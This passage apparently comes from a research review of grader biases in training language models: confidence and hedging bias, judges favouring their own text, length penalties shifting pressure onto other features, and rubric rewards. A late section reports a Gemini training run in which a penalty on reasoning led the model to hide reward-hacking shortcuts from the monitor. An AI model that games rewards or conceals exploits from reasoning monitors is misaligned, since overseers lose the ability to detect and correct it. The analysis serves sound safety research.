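Wen and colleagues replied, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that truncation is common in practice and that they had withheld the story on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. Their paper had not explained this and had presented the set-up as standard training. Nobody has rerun the human evaluation, so its verdicts remain valid as measurements of those particular policies. But on the story task, they show what happens when neither the policy nor the grader can see the evidence, and are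 weak evidence about preference training in general. The programming result is stronger. About a third of those problems were also truncated, but Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### When hedging is the fault

A policy that hedges every answer is no more honest than one that hedges none, because its hedges don't help a reader tell good answers from bad. Readers also have reason to prefer a direct answer when the policy can answer correctly. Some of the lower scores that graders give hedged answers might therefore be fair penalties for needless caution.

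This can't justify scoring a wrong answer higher for being direct, as all five reward models usually did, but it is a reason not to simply reward doubt. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 questions, with instructions to abstain when the evidence was missing. Neither model gave an unsupported answer, but each declined 10% of the questions it could have answered. That rate is rough because it represents at most five questions.

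Penalties for errors handle this objection better than a blanket bonus for hedging, because needless caution still lowers a policy's average score. With a penalty of 3 points, a policy that is 90% sure gives up 0.6 points on average by abstaining. Training on such incentives seems workable. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded policies for abstaining on questions with checkable answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

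Graders do prefer confident answers, if confident means unhedged. The evidence is strongest for reward models, which usually scored a direct answer higher even when it was wrong. It is somewhat weaker for LLM judges, because the tests covered only older ones. The bias is among the easier ones to reduce in a reward model, because a single direction accounts for most of it and removing that direction lowers accuracy only slightly. Training a policy to express the right amount of confidence is harder, because the reward has to depend on correctness, as it does for agreement, and most benchmarks that could check this still reward guessing.

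## Do graders favour text that resembles their own?

Developers often use the same model, or two models from one family, to write answers and to judge them. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. It can raise the ranking of a company's models on a leaderboard that one of them judges, and a policy trained on its own scores may be rewarded for habits it already has. Self-preference is harder to measure than a preference for length or headings because it depends on who wrote the text and on what the text contains.

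### Separating bias from merit

A strong model that usually picks its own answers may be right, so its win rate alone can't show bias. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B compare its own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, slightly less often than a panel of three other models, which chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time.

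They treat the panel's verdicts as *gold judgments* and define a bias measure, the DBG score:

DBG = (judge's win rate for its own answers) − (gold win rate for the same answers).

The panel is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for people. On 100 test pairs, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

The DBG score counts a poor judge's random mistakes as self-preference, so it can exaggerate the bias of small models. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter one scored 2.1. All the Qwen models competed against Llama 3.1 70B, which writes much better answers than a tiny model can. Suppose the smallest model deserves to win 8% of comparisons but picks winners at random. It would pick itself 50% of the time and get a DBG score of 42, even though it has no preference for its own text.

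Questions with checkable answers make it possible to test whether a judge favours its own text without relying on a panel's opinion of which answer is better. The usual test takes questions that the judge answered wrongly, pairs each wrong answer with a correct one, and counts how often the judge picks its own. But a model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution, so picking its own answer doesn't necessarily show that it favours its own text.

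Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They took the cases in which the judge's own answer was the worse one, found other models whose answers to the same question were also worse, and ran those against the same better answer. Self-preference is then the difference

P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer).

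Under this control, a judge that merely can't tell good text from bad gets a self-preference score of zero. The team applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 evaluation pairs. About half of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant, and 44% changed to show either no bias or a bias against the judge's own text. On average, the control removed 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the older method.

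The average hides some large effects because judges with negative scores cancel out those with positive ones. The table shows the Qwen2.5 models on open-ended prompts (AlpacaEval) and multiple-choice questions (MMLU). "Raw" is the percentage of cases in which the judge picked its own worse answer, and "excess" is what remained after the control, in percentage points.

| Qwen2.5 judge | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, excess | MMLU, raw | MMLU, excess |
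|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8 | −0.2 | – | – |
| 1.5B | 48.7 | −0.4 | – | – |
| 3B | 41.4 | −2.3 | 53.9 | 2.8 |
| 7B | 37.6 | 4.9 | 52.8 | 10.3 |
| 14B | 24.9 | 9.2 | 60.0 | 12.9 |
| 32B | 22.3 | 11.9 | 67.6 | 17.1 |
| 72B | – | – | 62.0 | 19.3 |

The AlpacaEval columns reuse the answers that Chen and colleagues released but lead to the opposite conclusion about size. The 0.5-billion model chose roughly at random. Larger Qwen judges were more accurate, because they picked their own worse answers less often, but also more biased, because more of those mistakes came from self-preference.

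The judge might instead still treat its own wrong conclusion as correct, and reject other models' wrong answers only because their conclusions differ. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by keeping only other models' answers that made the same mistake. The results were similar, though less precise.

### Are stronger models more biased?

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and the team treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equally good. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good answers from other models, with each pair shown in both orders. A model's bias score is the share of these pairs in which it picked its own answer both times, minus the share of pairs written by other models in which it picked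 a designated answer both times.

Eight models favoured their own output, nine favoured their rivals' output, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own output in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that stronger models are often more biased, but their results don't support this as a general rule. They found no clear correlation between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. Among the 13 models that reliably spotted clearly better answers, six favoured their own answers by a wide margin, four favoured other models' answers and three were roughly neutral. Some individual scores also look unreliable. The thinking version of Qwen3 scores 0.34 to 0.54 on the three task types that make up 86% of the prompts, yet only 0.12 overall.

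The two studies are compatible. Within the Qwen family, larger models show more self-preference on two kinds of task, but among models from different companies, differences in training seem to matter more than capability. A developer therefore can't tell from a judge's capability whether it will be more or less biased.

Neither study fully separates a judge's preference for its own text from a preference for a kind of text. Yang and colleagues say their baseline removes general stylistic tastes, but it is about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style the judge prefers. This is because the baseline uses pairs of answers by other models, and either answer can be the designated one. A judge that likes lists from anyone, and writes many itself, would therefore count as self-preferring. Its score would also stay positive under Roytburg and colleagues' control unless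 the rival answers contained as many lists.

### Bias on objective criteria

Clear criteria should leave graders less room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using rubrics that a program can check. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, each criterion was one unit test, and the judge had to decide whether a piece of code would pass it. The table shows how often judges said code would pass a test that it had failed.

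| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it passed 128 of its own 337 failures. The twentyfold ratio overstates its self-preference, because a strong model's mistakes are harder for any judge to catch. A majority vote of five models, only one of which was GPT-5, still passed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of unrelated models. That suggests difficulty accounts for a factor of roughly four and self-preference for a factor of five. A direct control gives a similar result. On tests that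 both GPT-5 and a rival of similar strength had failed, GPT-5 was 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own code as the rival's.

Even this may reflect a repeated mistake rather than favouritism in the ordinary sense. A model that misreads a problem when it writes the code can misread it the same way when it checks the code, and so pass its own failures even with no sign that it had written the code.

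The effect was small on IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas. Nearly every judge had a ratio above 1, but few of these ratios were statistically significant. On HealthBench, where doctors' criteria for medical advice leave more to judgment, the reference was a majority vote of five models. After an adjustment for its general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points out of 100 more than the reference did, and a few points can decide the order of leading models. The smallest Gemma model gave itself 10.9 points more, while Llama 4 Maverick's score for itself almost exactly matched the reference.

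Pombal and colleagues found that, on IFEval, judges favoured their own answers much more when choosing between two answers than when checking one answer against criteria. Seeing both answers side by side may make it easier for a judge to recognise its own.

### Recognition, familiarity or style?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges favour text they recognise as their own. Models that were better at identifying their own news summaries also favoured them more, and fine-tuning strengthened both together. The later control weakens this evidence. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary test, they found no self-preference for recognition to explain. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked their own summaries about half the time when those were worse, and picked other models' worse summaries 18 to 23 percentage points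 more often.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour their own text because it is familiar, which doesn't require them to recognise it as theirs. A model's *perplexity* on a text measures how poorly it predicts the words, and is naturally low for its own outputs. Wataoka et al. found that judges overrate low-perplexity text regardless of who wrote it.

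Pombal and colleagues compared these explanations, along with length, by recalculating the self-preference ratio within groups of similar outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

| Outputs compared | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter by perplexity | 1.48 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Judge says the output is its own | 1.88 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| Judge says it is not its own | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.09 |
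| Shortest quarter | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| Longest quarter | 5.32 | 1.10 | 1.02 |

If familiarity were the only cause, the ratio would fall to 1 among equally familiar texts. It did on IFEval but not on code, and a very small bias remained on HealthBench. Only the most familiar quarter of texts is informative, because few of a judge's own outputs are unfamiliar enough to fall in the other three.

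Recognition was more strongly correlated with leniency on code, where judges were harsher on their own work when they failed to recognise it. Recognition may not cause the leniency, though, because a judge may claim the outputs that look correct to it. Mistaking a wrong output for a correct one would then lead the judge both to claim it and to grade it leniently. The perplexity and recognition tests also cover only nine open models, so they can't explain GPT-5's results. Length had the largest effect on code, perhaps because long programs are harder to check.

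Chen and colleagues tested the effect of style most directly, by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in each pair in one shared style. With an "attractive" style, the DBG score of the base Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. With a humorous style, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 8.4 to 5.9. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen on the same conversations. These models scored 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the companies' own chat versions. Some of the starting scores were probably random error, but rewriting wouldn't obviously make a judge more competent, so the drop after rewriting suggests that style matters.

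Style is compatible with the other two explanations, recognition and familiarity, because a judge can recognise a text or find it familiar only through the way it is written. The most likely explanation is that judges overrate the kind of text they produce, and that explicit recognition adds to the effect on some tasks. Any preference that remains after the style is changed may come from errors of substance that the judge shares with the text's writer, as in the coding example.

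### Relatives, descendants and reward models

If resemblance drives the bias, judges should also favour other models from their own family. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was 12 times as likely to pass incorrect answers from GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, as those from unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B was 9 times as likely to pass GPT-5's incorrect answers, a higher ratio than for its own, though this is probably partly because GPT-5's mistakes are subtler. On HealthBench, the smallest Gemma model overrated the two larger ones by 8 and 6 points.

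Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found the same pattern in models that judge image captions. Twelve models captioned 4,500 photographs, then scored their own and one another's captions. After the researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness and each caption writer's average score, all twelve models rated their own captions relatively highly. Models in some families, including the open LLaVA models, also favoured one another's captions. Koyama and colleagues suggest that shared components and training data may explain this.

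Shared training data can also link models from different companies. Developers often train a new model on answers written by a stronger one. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that a judge favours a model trained on the judge's own answers. This bias can occur even when a developer avoids using a model to judge itself, and outsiders can't check for it unless the developer discloses where the training data came from.

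Reward models don't write answers, but they can favour the style of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues found this preference in the reward models they had tested for length bias. The correlation between reward and closeness to a model's style averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.4 for individual models.

This kind of preference can matter more in training than plain self-preference. GRPO and best-of-N compare a policy's answers only with one another, so a bonus that every answer receives equally cancels out. But a bonus that varies with style would move the policy towards the favoured model's style, even if the two models were unrelated at the start.

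### What reduces it?

A panel of judges from different families is the simplest remedy. On LiveCodeBench, the five-model vote lowered GPT-5's ratio from 20.2 to 4.2 and Claude Sonnet's from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, no reduction was statistically significant. Koyama and colleagues also reduced the bias in caption scores by combining several judges, without losing agreement with people.

Panels cost more to run and don't remove mistakes that their members share. Pombal and colleagues found that judges tended to pass the same failures. Their regression doesn't support their claim that most of a panel's benefit comes from accurate judges, because it predicts the average of the members' separate ratios rather than the bias of their joint vote, and more accurate members had higher ratios.

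Changing the judge's instructions has helped in some cases. Yang and colleagues had four self-preferring judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority verdict. The bias fell by 31.5% on average, but by 70% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and much less for the other three. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was less reliable. It sometimes increased the bias in Yang and colleagues' tests, and Roytburg and colleagues found that it tended to do so in Qwen models.

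*Activation steering* adds a fixed direction to a judge's internal activations. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried it on Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. They used three outside models to decide which choices were justified. Three of the four steering directions reversed 97% of the judge's unjustified votes for its own summaries, but they also reversed 47% to 93% of the justified ones. The steering overcorrected, pushing the judge towards GPT-3.5's summary whether or not it was better. Fine-tuning the judge with DPO corrected 49% of the unjustified votes and overturned 11% of the justified ones, which may be a better trade-off. Adding a reminder about the bias to the judge's instructions corrected none of the unjustified votes.

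Score correction adjusts judges' results without changing the judges themselves. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to adjust how much each comparison changes a model's rating, partly according to how closely the answers resemble the judge's own. The training target was the average rating across all judges. Before the correction, judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above.

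The method trains judges to agree, so some of that narrowing is expected. The rise in their average correlation with human rankings, from 0.65 to 0.81 on 100 new prompts, is better evidence. But a consensus can't correct a bias that most of the judges share, and the method can make an unusually good judge worse.

Some graders do favour text that resembles their own, but early studies greatly overstated how much, because they counted ordinary errors as bias. The effect is large in a few strong judges, such as GPT-5 on code, while other judges disfavour text like their own. Lowering the scores that all judges give their own text would therefore make some of them less fair. It is safer to exclude models related to the policy, and models that wrote its training data, from judging it, and to compare how any judge scores its own failures with how it scores similar failures by other models.

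## When one bias is corrected, does the pressure move to another?

Researchers checked many of the corrections described so far only on fixed sets of answers. A policy in training writes its own answers, and their features are correlated. For example, heavily formatted answers tend to be longer, and hedging adds words. A correction that changes how length affects the score can therefore change the overall effect of hedging on the score, even if the grader scores hedging itself as before.

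Lamparth and colleagues named the harmful form of this effect *reward bias substitution*, in which a fix for one bias redirects optimisation onto another feature without improving true quality. They support the idea with two theorems, a training experiment, a re-test of two published corrections and a survey of 30 papers. The theorems show that the usual tests can miss substitution, but not how often it happens. The experiment shows that a length penalty can make a policy more confident and less accurate, though this may have a simpler cause than optimisation shifting from one bias to another.

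### How correcting length can raise confidence

Suppose a starting policy's answers vary in length and in expressed confidence. Both features are standardised, so the average is 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. Longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5. The reward model adds 0.5 points per unit of length and 0.3 per unit of confidence, and beta, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 1. These figures are made up for illustration.

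If the two features follow a joint normal distribution, optimisation moves the average of each one by its covariance with the reward, divided by beta:

shift in length = 0.5 + (−0.5 × 0.3) = +0.35

shift in confidence = 0.3 + (−0.5 × 0.5) = +0.05

The policy becomes longer but hardly more confident, because the reward for length favours long answers and long answers tend to hedge. Now a developer removes the length bias completely by setting its weight to zero:

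shift in length = −0.5 × 0.3 = −0.15

shift in confidence = 0.3

Confidence now rises six times as much as it did before the fix, although its weight in the reward never changed. The reward for length had been limiting this rise. Length ends slightly below its starting level because the confident answers that the reward still favours tend to be short.

Whether the shift in confidence grows or shrinks depends on how confidence correlates with length. If longer answers were more confident, with a correlation of +0.5, the same fix would cut the shift in confidence from 0.55 to 0.30. Correcting one bias can therefore weaken or strengthen another, and a developer can't predict which from the reward model's weights alone.

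### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a fix by comparing two policies trained from the same starting model, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality rose and whether the average of some other spurious feature changed. A feature is *spurious* here if true quality doesn't depend on it among answers that match on all the other features.

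| True quality | No other spurious feature shifts | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays level | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Adding accuracy to the worked example shows how the same fix can belong in different cells. Suppose true quality depends only on accuracy, the reward model also values accuracy, and accuracy is unrelated to confidence. If longer answers are somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of 0.2, removing the reward for length lowers average accuracy by 0.10 standard deviations. Confidence also shifts, so this is harmful substitution. If longer answers are somewhat less accurate, with a correlation of −0.2, the same fix raises average accuracy by 0.10 standard deviations and is a success with a side effect.

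Overcorrection may occur either because the fix is too strong or because the feature it removes carries real information about quality. Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying the fix at several partial strengths. If quality at any partial strength is higher than with no correction, the full fix was too strong. If quality only falls as the strength increases, a weaker fix won't help.

The outcome can also depend on which answers the developer used to estimate the bias. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that rose ever more steeply with a spurious feature such as length, then corrected it using two different test sets, with the same reward model and starting policy each time. On answers with typical values of the feature, its estimated weight was +1.0, and subtracting it lowered true quality by 0.10. On answers whose average value was 1.5 standard deviations lower, the estimate was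 −1.4. Subtracting this negative weight added a bonus for the feature, and true quality rose by 0.14.

### Why a test on fixed answers can't settle it

The first theorem covers every score a developer could compute from a fixed collection of answers, including accuracy on pairs, win rates, the correlation between reward and length, and any combination of these. Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting policies and keep the reward model, the fix and the test collection the same, so all the test scores are identical. They would be identical even if the test included the true quality of every answer. After optimisation, though, the fix succeeds for one policy, succeeds with a side effect for another, causes substitution for a third and overcorrects for the fourth.

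In the worked example, the outcome depended on how length, confidence and accuracy were correlated in the starting policy's answers. A collection of answers written by other models may not have the same correlations, and standard reward model benchmarks such as RewardBench use such collections. Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena grade a policy's own answers, but they don't report what happened to features such as confidence.

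This shows only that a fix can fail unnoticed, not how often real fixes do. The argument is also weaker when the test answers come from the starting policy, because a developer can then measure the relevant covariances directly and forecast which way each feature will initially move, as Wang and colleagues did. Their ranking of planted edits was no longer accurate later in training, so sampling from the starting policy is a useful early check but can't replace a training run.

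Many benchmarks also record only which answer scores higher, so doubling every reward doesn't change the result. In training, however, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta. A fix usually changes the spread of the rewards as well as their order. In the two-feature example, setting the length weight to zero reduces the reward's standard deviation from 0.44 to 0.30. If the developer then scales the rewards back to their original spread, the shift in confidence grows from 0.30 to 0.44. Training methods that divide rewards by their spread make a similar adjustment automatically.

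The second theorem shows that the developer can always tell success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection apart if they also have answers from both optimised policies and measure true quality and every spurious feature in those answers. The proof is short because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by exactly these measurements.

The theorem's assumptions are harder to meet than they first appear. Nobody has a direct measure of true quality for open-ended answers, or a complete list of spurious features. The theorem also assumes that both policies reach the exact optimum for their reward, which usually doesn't happen in real training. No feature may duplicate another, and each must be able to vary while the rest stay fixed. That last condition fails for the number of exclamation marks, for example, because a very short answer has room for only a few. Because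 the method compares averages, it would also miss a policy that became overconfident in half its answers and too hesitant in the other half.

In practice, researchers have to use a reference grader or a set of questions with known answers as a proxy for true quality, and they test a short list of features instead of a complete one. Lamparth and colleagues accept that when a fix passes such a test, the result shows only that none of the measured features replaced the corrected bias.

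### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

For their training experiment, Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. The grader was Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model, one of the five that Fein and colleagues had tested. From each score they subtracted a charge for length:

reward = reward model score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

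The experiments used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value. At λ = 8, an answer that is 34 tokens shorter gains 2.7 points.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Confidence as a guide to correctness (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence does not help tell correct answers from wrong ones. TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the policy answers in its own words. Accuracy did not change on MMLU, where the policy picks from a list of options.

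The penalty corrected length as intended, and a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have seen nothing wrong. Without the penalty, training left confidence, AUROC and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage, rather than training against this reward model alone.

### Did a bias move, or did useful words disappear?

Lamparth and colleagues classify this result as harmful substitution, because the pressure moved from length to confidence. That reading has some independent support. Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model strongly prefers direct answers to hedged ones, so it would reward a policy for dropping its hedges.

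But the result doesn't require the reward model to have any such preference. "I'm not certain, but it may have been" is longer than "It was", so a large enough penalty per token removes hedges by itself. In the two-feature example, if the reward gives no points for confidence and subtracts 0.5 points per unit of length, confidence still rises by 0.25 because short answers tend to be more confident.

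The fall in accuracy may have an even simpler explanation. A small model might recall a fact more reliably if it first writes a sentence or two of background, which a length penalty discourages. MMLU accuracy could have held up because multiple-choice questions include the right answer among the options. If so, the policy lost detail that had been helping it, and calling the result substitution wrongly suggests that a second bias did the harm.

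The size of the penalty also matters, because it was fixed rather than based on how much this reward model favours length. Fein and colleagues had found that the model already gave lower scores to padded maths solutions, though it somewhat favoured longer answers to everyday prompts. A penalty larger than the original bias creates a preference for short answers. In the worked example, with the confidence weight still at 0.3, changing the length weight from +0.5 to −0.5 would raise the shift in confidence from 0.05 to 0.55, whereas removing the length bias exactly would raise it only to 0.30.

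Two experiments would help separate these explanations. One would remove the reward model's preference for direct answers, using the projection that Fein and colleagues developed, and then repeat the training. If confidence rose just as much, that preference would not be the cause. The other would ask the penalised policies to answer TriviaQA questions at greater length. If their accuracy recovered, the missing detail would be the likely reason for the drop. Correcting the confidence bias too would help developers if the pressure had moved there, whereas a weaker length penalty would help if the policy had lost useful detail.

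The experiment also covers only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The 15-point drop may not carry over to larger models, which know more and may depend less on writing out their reasoning before they answer. There is broader evidence that reward changes affect untargeted features, including the formatting edits by Wang and colleagues that also changed answer length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Miao and colleagues in which some reward hacking remained after a length penalty, and earlier work on image classifiers in which suppressing one shortcut strengthened others.

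### Endorsing someone takes fewer words

The pressure might also move to sycophancy. To see whether sycophancy is linked to length, Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 open-ended answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault. A language model labelled each answer by whether it endorsed the poster. After adjustment for the model and the post, endorsing answers were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0).

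This makes sense, because telling people they were wrong usually takes explanation and some tact. The link almost vanished when the researchers asked the models separately for a yes-or-no verdict on the poster. Answers were only 15 characters shorter when the verdict favoured the poster, and the interval just included zero.

A penalty on length should then, by the covariance rule, make a policy somewhat more likely to endorse what users did. The training experiment gives no sign of this. The researchers measured sycophancy by how often the policy's answers flipped, and that rate did not change significantly as the penalty increased. Flipping answers and endorsing conduct are probably different behaviours, since a policy can hold to a fact under pressure and still side with a user in a quarrel. Nobody has yet counted endorsements of conduct before and after training with a length penalty,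 so the link between length and endorsement shows only that training could substitute one for the other.

### Re-testing published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length corrections on five reward models, using best-of-N selection. One was Fein and colleagues' projection. The other, from Huang and colleagues' *Post-hoc reward calibration* (2025), estimates the average reward of answers of similar length and subtracts it from each answer's score.

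On AlpacaEval prompts, the calibration method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. Best-of-N, however, compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models all favoured shorter answers after calibration, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On grade-school maths, all five models favoured longer answers within prompts after calibration, and for the four newer ones the correlation was again stronger than before.

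Differences between prompts could explain both results. If questions calling for long answers get higher rewards whatever the policy writes, length and reward will correlate in the pooled data, even if the longer of two answers to the same question gets no higher reward. Removing that correlation then penalises the longer answer. In maths, hard problems may need long solutions and get low rewards, so the same procedure would give longer solutions a bonus. Lamparth and colleagues recommend subtracting each prompt's average from both reward and length before estimating the bias.

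The effects on quality were mixed. With the calibration method, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on the maths problems dropped by 3.6 points in one case. Across the re-test, two of the quality declines were larger than sampling error would explain. The projection still improved results for four of the five reward models. So a good score on the pooled test did not guarantee better selections, but most of the corrections did no clear harm. The re-test didn't measure confidence or sycophancy, so it can't show whether the failures were overcorrection or substitution.

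Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting preference-trained models and found none with enough evidence to establish a clean success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the re-test of their corrections. Another 12 reported that quality improved after optimisation, but did not track enough other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining 13 did not measure quality after optimisation. None of the 30 measured how confident an optimised policy's answers were, although graders favour confident answers, which makes confidence an obvious place to look for damage from a length penalty.

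The finding is that measurements are missing, which doesn't show that most of the 30 corrections failed. The 12 papers that report better answers after optimisation show improvement in what developers usually care about most. A side effect on confidence would still matter to users who rely on a policy's hedges to decide what to check.

### What to measure after a fix

The theorems lead to a practical set of tests. Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a correction should:

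- optimise a policy against the corrected reward model, by best-of-N or a short training run, and report the change in true quality;
- measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers, whichever of them the fix was meant to change;
- report the spread of rewards before and after the fix;
- repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different families.

Best-of-N makes the first two practical but is unaffected by reward spread, so a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should also do at least a short reinforcement learning run. The last item follows directly from the first theorem, in which only the starting policy varied. Testing two starting policies won't cover every case, but it can show that a fix depends on where training starts.

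These tests are still needed when several biases are corrected at once. A joint correction for length, confidence and sycophancy can still push a policy towards another feature, such as jargon or emotional tone, and a fixed collection of answers may not reveal the shift. Evaluators should therefore measure features beyond the ones they correct.

### A penalty on what a model writes in its reasoning

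A training accident at Google had a similar result with a different kind of grader signal. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting the reward without doing the task properly) also reached the model's written reasoning by mistake. No production model came from the run.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Judged by the reasoning alone, the model seemed to be taking far fewer shortcuts. But features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of shortcuts,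 then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of training as at the start. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions, though the evidence is a comparison of two runs. With the penalty, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end of training.

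The mechanism is more direct than in the length experiment because it doesn't depend on a correlation between two surface features. The task still rewarded successful shortcuts, and the penalty applied to shortcuts the model discussed, so the model scored highest by taking one without mentioning it. In both cases, the penalised measure improved while unpenalised behaviour got worse. The consequences at Google could be more serious, because developers read a model's reasoning to detect when it is exploiting a grader, and this penalty made the reasoning less useful for that. Google says it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and gives this run as an example of why.

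## Do itemised rubrics stop the exploits?

A developer can replace an overall score with a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria, instead of correcting the score for one bias after another. A reward model combines what it learned from raters into a single number, and nobody can see how much of that number is a bonus for length. Anyone can read a rubric to see what earns points. A criterion such as "says that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy" gives no credit for bullet points or a friendly tone.

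In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early paper on the method, a language model writes criteria from a question and a reference answer and sorts them into essential facts, important reasoning, optional extras and common pitfalls. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on these rubrics beat training on a judge's overall ratings by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

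Rubrics haven't stopped the exploits, though. Length in particular comes back, because a longer answer can meet more criteria.

### How another paragraph earns points

For each criterion k, with weight w, the judge records g = 1 if the answer meets it and g = 0 if not. Criteria with positive weights describe things an answer should have, and criteria with negative weights describe faults. The reward is the weighted share of good outcomes:

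R = [ Σ w·g (positive criteria) + Σ |w|·(1 − g) (negative criteria) ] / Σ |w|.

Suppose someone asks how to treat a sprained ankle, and the rubric has five criteria: rest (5 points), ice (4), compression (3), a suitable painkiller (4) and the signs that call for a doctor (4). A short, accurate answer covers the first three and scores 12/20. The policy then adds a paragraph that names a suitable painkiller but gives a dangerous dose. The score rises to 16/20 because no criterion covers the dose.

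Adding a 2-point criterion for having no false statements doesn't solve this. The short answer now scores 14/22 (64%) and the longer one 16/22 (73%). The criterion is also all-or-nothing, so after one false statement the policy loses no further points for making more.

### Credit that the judge shouldn't give

A policy can earn undeserved reward from a rubric when the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or when the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, they used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, for one run and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, for another, with all other settings the same.

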